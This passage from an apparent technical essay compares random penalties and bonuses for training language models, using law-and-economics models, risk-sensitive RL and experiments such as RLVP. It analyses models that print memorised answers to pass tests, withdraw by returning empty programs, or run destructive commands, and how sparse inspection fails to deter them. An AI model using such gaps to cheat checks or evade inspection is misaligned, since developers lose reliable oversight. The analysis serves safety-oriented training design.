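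Q-learning with a fixed learning rate gives extra weight to recent outcomes. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues used, the last ten outcomes carry 65% of the weight in an estimate. A rare penalty can therefore deter violations more than its expected value warrants. Suppose an agent in the running example values violation at 1 and compliance at 0. One penalty lowers the value of violation to −0.2, and the agent stops violating except when it explores. It needs two unpunished violations to bring the value back above zero. If it explores 1% of the time and picks each action equally often, this takes about 400 steps on average. A policy-gradient learner doesn't stop this abruptly, because its probability of violating changes gradually.

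Friesen's result is no reason to expect severe penalties to work better on an ordinary trained model, because the standard objective contains no risk aversion. Confusion about what caused a penalty is also less of a problem when the model gives a single response, because the training program attaches the score to that response. But in a long task, plain REINFORCE can penalise every action before the penalty, and it needs many samples to single out the one responsible.

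Cooperation among Zhao's agents collapses abruptly only because punishing reduces the punishers' own rewards and they learn to avoid that loss. The collapse shouldn't occur when a developer pays for a fixed inspection scheme.

Inspecting heavily at the start of training could still be useful, because it would reduce violations before they become common. The inspections would have to continue afterwards, since any violation that gains reward and goes unpunished becomes more likely again. In the experiments by Erev and colleagues, the enforcer could still punish late violations because punishing the early ones hadn't used up the budget. A developer wouldn't make the same saving, because the budget in those experiments counted punishments, whereas a developer pays for every inspection, including those that find nothing wrong.

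## Who bears the risk

The penalty and bonus schemes in the running example give the same average incentive to comply, but they attach risk to different behaviour. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest state that, in general, random bonuses put risk on those who comply and random penalties put it on those who violate.

### How each scheme divides the spread

Suppose again that a violation gains 1 and that an inspector checks one response in ten without making mistakes.

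| Scheme | Behaviour | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 12 | Violation | −0.2 | 3.6 |
| Penalty of 12 | Compliance | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 12 | Violation | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus of 12 | Compliance | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Compliance earns 0.2 more on average than violation under either scheme. The standard deviation is also the same, at 12 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 3.6, but violators bear this risk when penalties are randomised and compliers bear it when rewards are.

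The difference comes from how each scheme treats uninspected responses. A penalty scheme treats them like responses that passed inspection, so an agent that complies gets the same reward whether or not it is inspected. A bonus scheme treats them like responses that failed, so inspection doesn't affect the reward of an agent that violates.

In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci illustrate this with a building contract. The client can check only 10% of the time whether the builder finished on schedule. One contract pays $100, less a $90 penalty if the client finds the work late. The other pays $91, plus a $90 bonus if the client finds it on time. A punctual builder averages $100 under both contracts and a late one averages $91. Under the penalty contract, the punctual builder always receives $100, while the late builder receives $10 if the client checks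 and $100 otherwise. Under the bonus contract, the late builder always receives $91, while the punctual builder receives $181 if the client checks and $91 otherwise.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that even a bonus can create risk for violators, as a penalty does, if an employer pays it to everyone and takes it back from anyone caught shirking. In the running example, this would mean adding 12 to the reward for every response and removing it from inspected violations, which is the penalty scheme plus a constant.

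Under a penalty scheme, nobody pays a penalty if everyone complies and the inspector makes no mistakes, so the scheme creates no risk. A bonus scheme with full compliance puts everyone in a lottery. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a rule that costs each person $2 to follow and offers a 10% chance of a $30 reward. The winners end up $28 better off and everyone else $2 worse off.

Because of false positives, those who comply also bear some risk of a penalty. With an FPR of 0.1, the inspector wrongly flags 1% of all compliant responses. A compliant response then receives −0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 12 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.2. This is a third of the standard deviation that a violator faces under a perfect inspector, and it remains even if nobody violates. If a designer raises the penalty to make up for the inspector's errors, the standard deviation rises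 in proportion.

A designer can also combine penalties and bonuses. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that this exposes both violators and compliers to risk, but each group's share can be smaller. With a penalty of 6 for inspected violations and a bonus of 6 for inspected compliance, violation earns 0.4 on average and compliance earns 0.6. The difference is still 0.2, but the standard deviation is 1.8 for each behaviour instead of 3.6 for one of them.

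### What the spread means for a trained policy

Economists treat risk as a cost because most people dislike it. A policy owns no wealth, and the standard training objective contains only the average return, so the spread of returns does not in itself count against the policy. If the spread matters at all, it matters through the updates. The rest of this argument is a calculation from the update rule, not an experimental result.

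A random penalty adds noise to the updates that follow violations, and a random bonus adds noise to the updates that follow compliance. In the running example, a learner needs about 1,296 violations before the difference of 0.2 stands out from the noise of the penalty. With the bonus, it needs the same number of compliant responses instead. If 1% of responses are violations, the learner must sample about 130,000 responses under the penalty and about 1,300 under the bonus.

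As violations become rare, a penalty's average push towards compliance shrinks, and so does the noise from inspection. For the one-parameter policy with violation probability q, the average push is 0.2 × q × (1 − q), and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.6 × √q × (1 − q). When q falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the push falls from 0.05 to 0.002 and the noise falls from 1.27 to 0.36. Because the push shrinks faster, the penalty becomes an unreliable way to remove the last few violations, though it also disturbs the policy less.

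A random bonus continues to affect compliant responses after these have become nearly everything the model produces. Suppose a policy chooses between ten equally likely programs, one of which is a violation, and has a separate adjustable parameter for each. The inspection noise in one update has a total variance of 1.2 under the penalty and 10.5 under the bonus. Most of the bonus noise shifts probability among the nine compliant programs, favouring whichever ones the inspector happened to check. For the violation's own parameter, the variance is only 0.12 under the bonus, compared with 1.05 under the penalty, so the bonus gives clearer information about whether to violate.

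If the inspector sometimes flags compliant responses, the noise from a penalty no longer fades to zero. GRPO can also magnify this noise. If the inspector wrongly flags one of eight compliant responses that would otherwise score the same, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the penalty.

### Using one threat many times

A threat can influence people without being carried out, which gives penalties another advantage over bonuses. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) describes a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, but the criminal repeats the threat the next day, and the owner ends up paying $180 to save a painting worth $100. A promised reward of $100 can't be reused this way, because whoever promised it has to pay as soon as the other person complies.

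The same paper describes a dictator who rules the world with a single bullet. Each citizen in turn prefers obeying to being shot, so the dictator never fires and can threaten the next citizen with the same bullet. One citizen could end his power by disobeying and being shot, but nobody wants to do that. In the formal version, n agents each face a cost C of complying. Bonuses must add up to at least nC to make them all comply, whereas one punishment of size C is enough if the agents can't coordinate. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's later work adds that the agents must know the order in which the enforcer will check them.

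Most of this advantage disappears in reinforcement learning. A reward signal has no budget, so a developer can add 12 to the reward for a million responses as easily as for one. Inspection is the scarce resource, and the developer pays for each inspection whether or not the response complies.

An ordinary policy also learns only from the penalties it receives, so a threat that nobody carries out has no effect on it.

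According to the 2005 paper, repeated threats also have a disadvantage, because people may refuse to enter a relationship at all if they fear that the other side will keep using the same threat.

### When agents can withdraw

*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) studies people who can comply with a rule, violate it or stay out of the activity it regulates. For example, a landlord who treats all tenants fairly may still leave the rental business for fear of a mistaken discrimination ruling.

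In their worked example, the inspector checks everyone and reaches the right verdict three times out of four. The cost of complying varies evenly between 0 and 1. Taking part is worth 1.5 to some agents and 0.5 to the others, and staying out is worth nothing. The table applies their figures to 100 agents, 80 of whom value taking part at 0.5.

| Scheme | Comply | Violate | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
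| Penalty of 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Penalty of 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Bonus of 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling the penalty makes all ten violators comply. But it also raises the average loss per false accusation from 0.25 to 0.5, which cancels the lower benefit. The 20 compliers with that lower benefit now leave, so the number of compliers falls from 30 to 20. This happens whenever more than two thirds of the agents have the lower benefit. The share of participants who comply rises here from 75% to 100%, but Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show that it can fall in other cases.

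If a bonus replaces the penalty, all agents take part, but half of them violate. Without a penalty, taking part is worthwhile even for agents who don't intend to comply, and the inspector mistakenly gives the bonus to one violator in four.

Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov report that random inspection doesn't change these conclusions. A compliant agent then loses p × FPR × f on average, so more frequent inspection can drive agents out, just as a heavier penalty can.

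A coding model can withdraw by returning an empty program. Suppose that an empty program scores 0, a program that passes its tests earns 1, and memorised answers always pass. The inspector checks one program in ten. Of those it checks, it flags 90% of the programs that print memorised answers, 10% of honest attempts and no empty programs, and each flag carries a penalty of 12. Printing memorised answers then averages −0.08. An honest attempt averages its chance of passing minus 0.12, so the model does best to return an empty program for any problem it would solve less than 12% of the time. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 24%, and the model stops learning how to solve the hard problems it no longer attempts.

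The developer could offset the average penalty from false accusations by adding 0.12 to the score of every non-empty program. Honest attempts would then never average less than zero. But memorised answers would average 0.04, so on problems that the model solves less than 4% of the time, the best policy would change from withdrawing to cheating.

Moving part of the penalty into a bonus has a similar effect. In Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's model, whether someone complies depends on the sum of the bonus and the penalty, while whether they take part at all depends on the balance between them.

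### Inaction in language-model agents

In the *RLVP* experiments, language models withdrew during training. Software checked every action against fixed rules, so the penalties weren't random. The results therefore concern the effects of penalties in general.

The clearest case is the collapse under penalties alone, mentioned earlier. Qwen3-30B, a language model, was trained to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step. The only reward signal was a penalty for erroneous steps, and all three training runs failed. Mistaken penalties can't explain the failures, because the software's verdicts were correct. Adding a bonus prevented failure in only one of three runs. Three other reward schemes, which used no penalties, kept working in every run.

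A reward for finishing the task normally prevents this collapse, but it has no effect while every attempt fails. If all the responses in a GRPO group fail, they receive the same task reward, and only the penalty distinguishes them. Training then favours the response with the smallest penalty, which may be the one that attempted the least.

*RLVP* gives four design rules for avoiding this trap:

- Penalise specific actions that software can verify, not a lack of progress.
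- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main incentive.
- Pair each penalty with a bonus for the corresponding compliant action.
- Make sure that the model sometimes produces the compliant action early in training, and that it can't easily fake it.

The main test on a realistic benchmark used TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. With penalties for destructive commands, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.66 violations per episode over five runs, compared with 3.71 when training rewarded only the outcome. It also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so the penalties hadn't made it passive. However, it solved 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% without the penalties. Success rates this low can't show whether the penalties would hold back a more capable agent, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

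The experimenters also tested versions of the method with parts removed, on simpler administration and customer-service tasks. Models trained on outcomes alone solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. A penalty without the matching bonus and demonstrations gave inconsistent results from run to run. Only the full method, which also phased out the penalties and bonuses once the model complied, reliably achieved both high success and almost no violations.

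Demonstrations mattered most when the model never complied by chance. In one task, it had to read an access-control file and request permission before changing a protected file. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions stated the rule, so a bonus had nothing to reinforce. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed. Adding a single demonstration raised the success rate to 100% on separate test tasks.

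Badly chosen rules can also cause inaction. On an airline customer service benchmark, general rules such as confirming before acting made the model avoid risky actions altogether, and training collapsed within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented the collapse, but on average did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

Finally, the experimenters replaced the fixed rules with a copy of the model acting as judge. The judge caught every violation, but 6% of its flags were wrong. Violations averaged 0.94 per episode with the judge and 0.38 with the rules, and the model trained with the judge never completed a task. *RLVP* attributes these worse results to the false flags. It also calls 6% the false positive rate, but that term means the share of compliant actions that were flagged. The comparison is also less decisive than the paper suggests, because task success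 with the rules averaged 33% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 points, as it would if one run had succeeded completely and the other two had failed completely.

### When the designer doesn't know what the agent can do

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue for bonuses when a lawmaker can't tell what each person is able to do. A law that fined people for failing to write good songs would punish everyone without musical talent. In another of their examples, 100 of a province's million residents have information about a criminal organisation, but the government doesn't know which 100. It could pay $1 million to each person who comes forward, or fine everyone else $1 million. The informants have the same incentive either way, but the fine also applies to the 999,900 people who have no information.

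The argument reverses when most people cannot break a rule. Few people know how to hack a computer, so a bonus for not hacking would mostly go to people who could not have hacked anyway. If applying a bonus costs as much as applying a penalty, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's rule is to use bonuses when fewer than half the agents will comply, and penalties otherwise.

A developer pays nothing to apply a penalty or a reward, but a similar argument holds because random inspection can add noise to training. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem, and the developer inspects each response with probability 0.1 and deducts 12 points if it failed. In a GRPO group of eight, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one response is inspected. The update then makes the inspected failures less likely and the others more likely, although all of them failed. If the developer instead gives a bonus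 for inspected responses that solve the problem, every response scores 0 and the policy doesn't change.

On a task that offers no way to cheat, a random bonus for honesty produces meaningless updates in 57% of groups, while a random penalty for cheating produces none. A developer who doesn't know how capable the model is can therefore penalise memorised answers, which any model can avoid printing, and reward correct programs, which the model may not yet be able to write.

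## How risk aversion changes the effect

A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average score to reduce variation in its score. It is therefore easier to deter with a random penalty, which makes violations risky, and harder to motivate with a random bonus, which makes compliance risky. Developers can build risk aversion into the training objective, and several groups have done so for language models.

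### Exponential utility

Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which turns each outcome into a number. The agent then chooses the option with the highest average utility. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest use exponential utility:

u(x) = 1 − exp(−a × x)

Here x is what the agent ends up with, and a is its risk coefficient. If a is positive, each extra point adds less utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse. As a approaches zero, the agent becomes risk-neutral.

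The certainty equivalent (CE) of a random score X is the sure score that the agent values equally:

CE = −(1/a) × ln E[ exp(−a × X) ]

With a = 0.2, a coin toss between 0 and 12 has a certainty equivalent of about 3.0, although it averages 6.

Bonuses also make people richer and penalties make them poorer, which can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to risk. Under logarithmic utility, for example, a person with savings of 12 would violate under the bonus scheme in the running example, while a person with savings of 100 would comply. Exponential utility removes this complication because adding savings of w to every outcome multiplies every exp(−a × x) by the same factor, exp(−a × w), which cancels when the agent compares its options.

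Adding a constant to every reward in training doesn't change which policy is optimal under an exponential-utility objective, but multiplying every reward by ten can, because it has the same effect as multiplying the risk-aversion coefficient *a* by ten.

### How large the penalty or bonus must be

Let g again be the gain from a violation, or equivalently the effort that a violator saves. The agent prefers the behaviour with the smaller average of exp(−a × x). Under the penalty scheme, this average is 1 for compliance and exp(−a × g) × [1 − p + p × exp(a × f)] for a violation. Compliance is therefore better when

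p × [exp(a × f) − 1] > exp(a × g) − 1

Under the bonus scheme, the average is 1 − p + p × exp(−a × B) for compliance and exp(−a × g) for a violation, so compliance is better when

p × [1 − exp(−a × B)] > 1 − exp(−a × g)

When a is very small, these become the earlier conditions, p × f > g and p × B > g. The table gives the smallest penalty or bonus that makes compliance at least as good as a violation when g is 1 and the risk-averse agent has a coefficient of 0.2.

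| Inspection probability | Risk-neutral agent, penalty or bonus | Risk-averse agent, penalty | Risk-averse agent, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.8 | none is enough |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15.7 | none is enough |

No bonus works in the last two rows because 1 − exp(−a × B) cannot exceed 1. A bonus can therefore work only if the inspection probability is above 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. At an inspection probability of 0.1, even an infinitely large bonus has a certainty equivalent of only 0.53, which is less than the sure gain of 1 from violating.

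In the running example, the penalty of 12 gives a violation a certainty equivalent of −2.5, compared with an average of −0.2. The bonus of 12 gives compliance a certainty equivalent of 0.48, compared with an average of 1.2, so the agent violates under the bonus. Slight risk aversion is enough to cause this failure, since the bonus stops working once the risk-aversion coefficient *a* exceeds about 0.034.

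If the penalty and bonus both stay at 12, the inspector can instead adjust how often to check. The risk-neutral agent complies under either scheme if the inspection probability is above 8.3%. For the risk-averse agent, the threshold is 2.2% with the penalty and 19.9% with the bonus.

Variance alone doesn't explain these numbers. A common approximation to the certainty equivalent subtracts a/2 times the variance from the average. It gives −1.5 for a violation under the penalty and −0.1 for compliance under the bonus, both far from the true values. The variance is the same in both cases, but exponential utility gives much more weight to a rare bad outcome than to a rare good one.

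### Lower penalties and the cost of risk

Becker's argument for rare, heavy penalties seems stronger if offenders are risk-averse, because the penalty doesn't have to rise as fast as the inspection probability falls. In the table, cutting that probability from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a penalty less than three times as large, so the expected penalty falls from 0.58 to 0.16.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine is generally below the maximum when people are risk-averse. The state loses revenue as the expected fine falls, which reflects the burden of risk on those who still offend. If they are risk-averse enough, this burden can outweigh the savings on enforcement. But a higher fine may also deter more people, leaving fewer exposed to the risk. If the law fines only people who fail to meet a standard, and everyone meets it, nobody bears any risk and the maximum fine is best again.

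A developer collects no revenue from penalties, so the main concern is false positives. With exponential utility and an inspector who makes mistakes, the condition for a penalty becomes

p × [exp(a × f) − 1] × [TPR − exp(a × g) × FPR] > exp(a × g) − 1

Under risk aversion, false positives matter slightly more than missed violations. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a penalty of 6.7 is enough to deter a risk-averse agent, whereas a risk-neutral one requires 12.5. But if the developer keeps the penalty at 12, the risk of a false flag is equivalent to losing 0.48 per response for a compliant agent, instead of 0.12, so the agent has more reason to withdraw from the task.

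### Risk-seeking agents

A risk-seeking agent accepts a lower average score in exchange for more spread. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe it with the utility exp(l × x) − 1, where l is positive. The compliance conditions then swap places:

Penalty: p × [1 − exp(−l × f)] > 1 − exp(−l × g)

Bonus: p × [exp(l × B) − 1] > exp(l × g) − 1

With l = 0.2 and an inspection probability of 0.25, the agent complies if the bonus is about 3.2 or the penalty is about 6.5. If the inspection probability is 0.1, a bonus of about 5.8 is enough, but no penalty is large enough to make the agent comply. Even with an infinite penalty, a violation has a certainty equivalent of 0.47, because the agent puts so much weight on the 90% chance of escaping.

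Attitudes to risk can also depend on the type of sanction. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that much of the harm of prison may come from the stigma of having been there at all. If so, doubling a sentence less than doubles the harm, and people behave as if they were risk-seeking about its length, even if they are risk-averse about money.

### Training with exponential utility

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, put exponential utility into the training objective for language models. For each prompt, training maximises

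(1/β) × ln E[ exp(β × R) ]

This is the certainty equivalent with β = −a, so a negative β makes the objective risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. The policy-gradient update keeps its usual form, and only the advantage changes:

A = (1/β) × ( exp(β × R) / E[ exp(β × R) ] − 1 )

Suppose a policy in the running example violates half the time. The table shows the effect of setting β to −0.2.

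| Response | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Violation, not caught | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Violation, caught | −10.9 | −29.2 |
| Violation, average | −0.1 | −1.2 |

Risk aversion makes the average push against violations twelve times as strong. The updates also vary more, but by a smaller factor, so it takes about 59 sampled violations to tell that violating is worse, compared with 1,296 under the ordinary objective. Risk aversion can't shorten the wait for the first penalty, though.

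In practice, the training program estimates the average in the denominator from a group of responses. Jiang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, the step that made standard GRPO reinforce violations in the earlier group of eight. With four violations in the group and β = −0.2, the violators' advantages sum to about −2.2 on average, so training reduces violations. For a very large penalty, the required inspection probability falls from about 25% under standard GRPO to about 2.3% with their method.

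The main drawback is that the worst scores dominate the updates even when they are undeserved. If the inspector wrongly flags a compliant response, the response loses 12 points and its weight in the average rises elevenfold. A developer who rescales the rewards also has to choose β again, because β depends on their scale.

### Learning from the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes. At level α, it averages the worst fraction α of scores and ignores the rest. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise:

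CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[ max(η − Z, 0) ] }

Z is the score and η is a threshold that training adjusts. Only scores below the threshold affect the second term.

With α = 0.2, only the worst fifth of outcomes counts. In the running example, the inspector catches one violation in ten, so half of a violator's worst fifth is −11 and the other half is 1, for an average of −5. Compliance always scores 0, so the penalty works. Any penalty above 2 makes consistent compliance better than consistent violation.

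Violating always scores 1, while complying earns a bonus one time in ten and 0 otherwise. When only the worst fifth of outcomes are averaged, complying scores 0 however large the bonus is, so the bonus has no effect. It can work only if α is above 0.9, because the average then includes some of the best tenth of outcomes.

The cost is that training discards most of the data. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, give the weight of each response in the CVaR update as

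−(1/α) × max(z_α − R, 0)

where z_α is the score that marks off the worst fraction α. Every response above that score has a weight of zero. If half the responses in the running example are violations, z_0.2 is 0, so only the 5% of responses that are caught violations have any weight. Each of them has a weight of −55, and the other 95% have no effect on the policy. With the bonus scheme, no response scores below 0 and the policy doesn't change at all.

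However, ignoring high scores can help when a penalty is rare. At this policy, training also ignores the gain from every violation that goes undetected, so any penalty larger than 1 pushes the violation rate down no matter how rarely the inspector checks, although rarer checks make learning slower.

### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Exponential utility is difficult to combine with algorithms such as Q-learning, which update their estimates after every step and have no model of the environment. According to Ortega (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, this led Mihatsch and Neuneier to propose a different rule in 2002. Their rule changes how the learner responds to surprises instead of transforming the rewards. For a task with a single step, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

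V ← V + η₊ × δ if δ ≥ 0

V ← V + η₋ × δ if δ < 0

V is the current estimate of an option's value, and δ is the latest outcome minus V. The learning rate is η₊ when δ is positive and η₋ when it is negative. A learner with a larger η₋ than η₊ reacts more to bad surprises than to good ones, which makes it risk-averse. One parameter, κ, ranging from −1 to 1, can set both rates, with η₊ proportional to 1 − κ and η₋ proportional to 1 + κ. Setting κ = 0 makes the rates equal, which gives the ordinary rule.

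The estimate settles where good and bad surprises balance. For a violation in the running example with κ = 0.5, this happens when

0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − V) = 1.5 × 0.1 × (V + 11)

The solution is V = −2. An ordinary learner would reach the same value if the inspector checked 25% of violations instead of 10%. By the same calculation, the value of compliance under the bonus settles at 0.43, as if the inspector checked only 3.6% of compliant responses. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore 4 and the smallest sufficient bonus is 28. Unlike under exponential utility and CVaR at low levels, a large enough bonus always works under this rule, provided κ is below 1. With κ = −0.5, the agent instead needs a penalty of 28 or a bonus of 4.

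The unequal rates also make the effects of a penalty last longer. In the earlier Q-learning example, two unpunished violations undid one penalty. With κ = 0.5 and the same average learning rate of 0.1, one penalty lowers the value of violation to −0.8, and it takes 12 unpunished violations to undo it. The effect of a mistaken penalty for compliance would last just as long.

Another drawback, Ortega points out, is that the rule has no formal connection to the exponential objective, so a developer can't generally choose κ to reproduce a particular risk coefficient. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalised the approach by applying a utility function to δ, which allows different attitudes to gains and losses. It also showed that the resulting version of Q-learning provably converges and matched people's choices significantly better than the standard version.

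### Risk-sensitive training of language models

Recent work on language models has used both risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives. Liu and colleagues use risk aversion for safety. In ordinary training, many good responses can offset a rare, very harmful one, so they use CVaR to concentrate on the harmful response. Their method trains one model for a range of α, so that a user can choose a more cautious setting for medical advice than for creative writing.

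Their experiments also compared models trained at a single level against an earlier CVaR method, using Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards. The table gives the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Trained with α = 0.1: worst 20% / worst 80% | Trained with α = 0.9: worst 20% / worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 |
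| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Writing positive film reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 |

Training that concentrated on the worst responses improved them in every task. It lowered the broader average only for film reviews, where results varied so much between training runs that the difference of 0.10 could be chance. The single adjustable model performed almost as well as the models trained separately for each level of risk aversion. All these results rely on automated scoring, and the spread in scores came from variation in the model's responses, not from random inspection.

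Ren and colleagues also chose a risk-averse objective, but they wanted to make the model better at hard problems. Training often makes a language model overconfident in a few familiar solutions, so it stops exploring others. Their objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of scores, ordinary weight to the next 60%, and none to the best 20%. Because a single mathematics problem scores only 0 or 1, they added the scores of five different problems and applied the objective to the total.

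A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.7% on six difficult mathematics benchmarks after training with the risk-averse method, compared with 40.4% after GRPO. On easier problems, a model trained with a risk-seeking version quickly began to give less varied responses and improved less. But much of the benefit comes from grouping the problems. Without grouping, the risk-averse method averaged 65.8% on the easier benchmarks, slightly below GRPO's 66.6%.

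Jiang and colleagues had the same aim but used a risk-seeking objective instead of a risk-averse one. They argue that this helps a model escape its initial behaviour by giving more weight to rare successes. In a simple test with 100 options, they started the policy near an option worth 0.6, when the best was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, but risk-seeking training with a β of 4 or more found the best option.

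They then trained five language models on mathematics problems. The chance of finding at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was, on average, about 4 percentage points higher than with GRPO. First-attempt accuracy stayed about the same or improved, rising by about 2 points for three models. A β of 2 gave the best balance, since larger values slowed learning. The models also occasionally failed easy problems that models trained with GRPO solved every time.

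These two results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups measure risk over different things. Jiang and colleagues compare responses to the same problem, where a rare success on a hard problem is an unusually good outcome. Ren and colleagues compare totals across different problems, where hard problems produce the worst outcomes. Both methods therefore focus more of the training on hard problems. When scores can only be 0 or 1, neither attitude to risk changes which answer is best for a given problem.

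When random penalties and bonuses add other scores, the attitude to risk changes which behaviour is best. With the recommended β of 2, a violation in the running example has a certainty equivalent of 0.95, although its average score is −0.2. No penalty can deter it unless the inspector checks more than 86% of responses. At an inspection probability of 0.1, a random bonus of only about 2.1 is enough to deter it, compared with 10 under ordinary training. These figures are calculated from the objective, because Jiang and colleagues didn't train with random penalties or bonuses.

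## Whether trained models are risk-averse

Risk aversion can be a property of the training objective or of the finished model. An objective is risk-averse if its updates depend on the spread of the reward signal, as with exponential utility and CVaR. A finished model is risk-averse if it picks safer options, such as a sure $40 over a coin toss between $100 and nothing. Neither implies the other, and only the first changes how strongly a random penalty acts during training.

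### Why preferring the sure $40 doesn't strengthen a penalty

Suppose two models both commit the violation in the running example half the time, but one would take the sure $40 and the other the coin toss. If a developer trains both with REINFORCE, the first model's caution doesn't strengthen the penalty's effect, because no term in the update represents a model's attitude to gambles.

A preference for safe options can still affect which responses the model samples. If the prompt explains the inspection odds, a cautious model may comply from the start. But suppose the penalty is only 8, so that a violation earns 0.2 more reward on average than compliance. Ordinary training then makes violations more common on average whenever the model samples them, so its caution only delays them.

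Ordinary training can even remove risk aversion. If a developer rewards a model with its winnings from the choice above, the model learns to gamble, because the coin toss averages $50 and the safe option gives only $40. To teach it to take the $40, the developer has to reward the choice itself, for instance by giving 1 point for the safe option however the coin lands. The model then learns to avoid risk from a reward that isn't random.

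Conversely, a risk-averse objective needn't produce a model that avoids gambles. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the earlier CVaR method that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline. The method scored higher than every alternative on the prompts with the lowest rewards. This result concerns text quality on difficult prompts, so it gives no reason to expect the same model to prefer $40 to a coin toss.

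### The hot stove effect

A learner can come to avoid risky options even if its objective is risk-neutral. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. After a run of bad luck, the learner underestimates an option and stops trying it, so it never finds out that its estimate was too low. If it overestimates an option after good luck, it keeps trying it, and later outcomes correct the mistake. Since the errors are larger for options with more variable outcomes, the learner tends to end up choosing the safer ones.

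The running example shows this if the penalty is again 8. Suppose an agent keeps the average score of its past violations and keeps violating until that average falls below 0, the score for compliance. If the inspector catches the first violation, the average is −7 and the agent never violates again. The chance that the average ever falls below 0 is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 78%, by a standard result for random walks. The expected penalty of 0.8 is too small to deter a risk-neutral agent, but the random penalty permanently deters this agent in most cases. A certain penalty of 0.8 would never deter it, because every violation would score 0.2.

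The same effect works against a random bonus. Suppose the agent keeps complying only while its average bonus is at least 1, the sure gain from a violation. The bonus of 12 in the running example averages more than 1, but nine times out of ten the first compliant response earns nothing and the agent stops complying immediately. Including those that stop later, 97% of such agents eventually abandon compliance.

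This looks like risk aversion from the outside, but the remedy is different. An agent that occasionally retries the abandoned option will eventually correct its estimate. A policy-gradient learner always keeps some probability of retrying it, but the correction can be very slow because the average update shrinks as a behaviour becomes rare. A language model may never sample a very rare response again during training. An early false flag can therefore suppress useful behaviour as well as violations.

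### How language models choose between gambles

Researchers usually measure a trained model's attitude to risk by describing options and asking it to choose. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score reduced a model's appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models stayed cautious when prompted to take more risks, and their economic forecasts were also more cautious.

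However, a single number for "risk aversion" may not describe a model well. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted standard utility functions to models' choices. The functions fitted instruction-tuned models better than models with only pre-training or models tuned further on human preferences. If no utility function fits a model, a risk-aversion coefficient estimated from one set of gambles is a poor guide to its choices in another.

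Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave models personas and checked whether their choices suited the person described. The models did reasonably well in simple situations and worse in complex ones.

The way a model learns the odds may also affect how risk-averse it is. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models on gambles with stated probabilities and gambles presented through past outcomes, and ran a matching experiment on people. The models fell into clusters, and reasoning models differed from conversational ones. The gambles presented through past outcomes are more like random penalties, since training never states the inspection probability. But the model still reads those outcomes in its prompt, whereas a penalty in training changes its parameters.

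Developers can also shift a model's choices without further training. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) extracted a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its risk preferences, and added it back while the model was running. This changed the model's risky decisions, its judgements of risk, and its writing about risk, with more control than two alternative methods.

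### Training a model to avoid risk

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, asked whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. The training gambles had prizes of up to $100, and the target was exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, for which a coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth about $38. They tested the models on choices between a "Cooperate" option, with a likelier but moderate payoff, and a "Rebel" option, with a less likely but far larger one.

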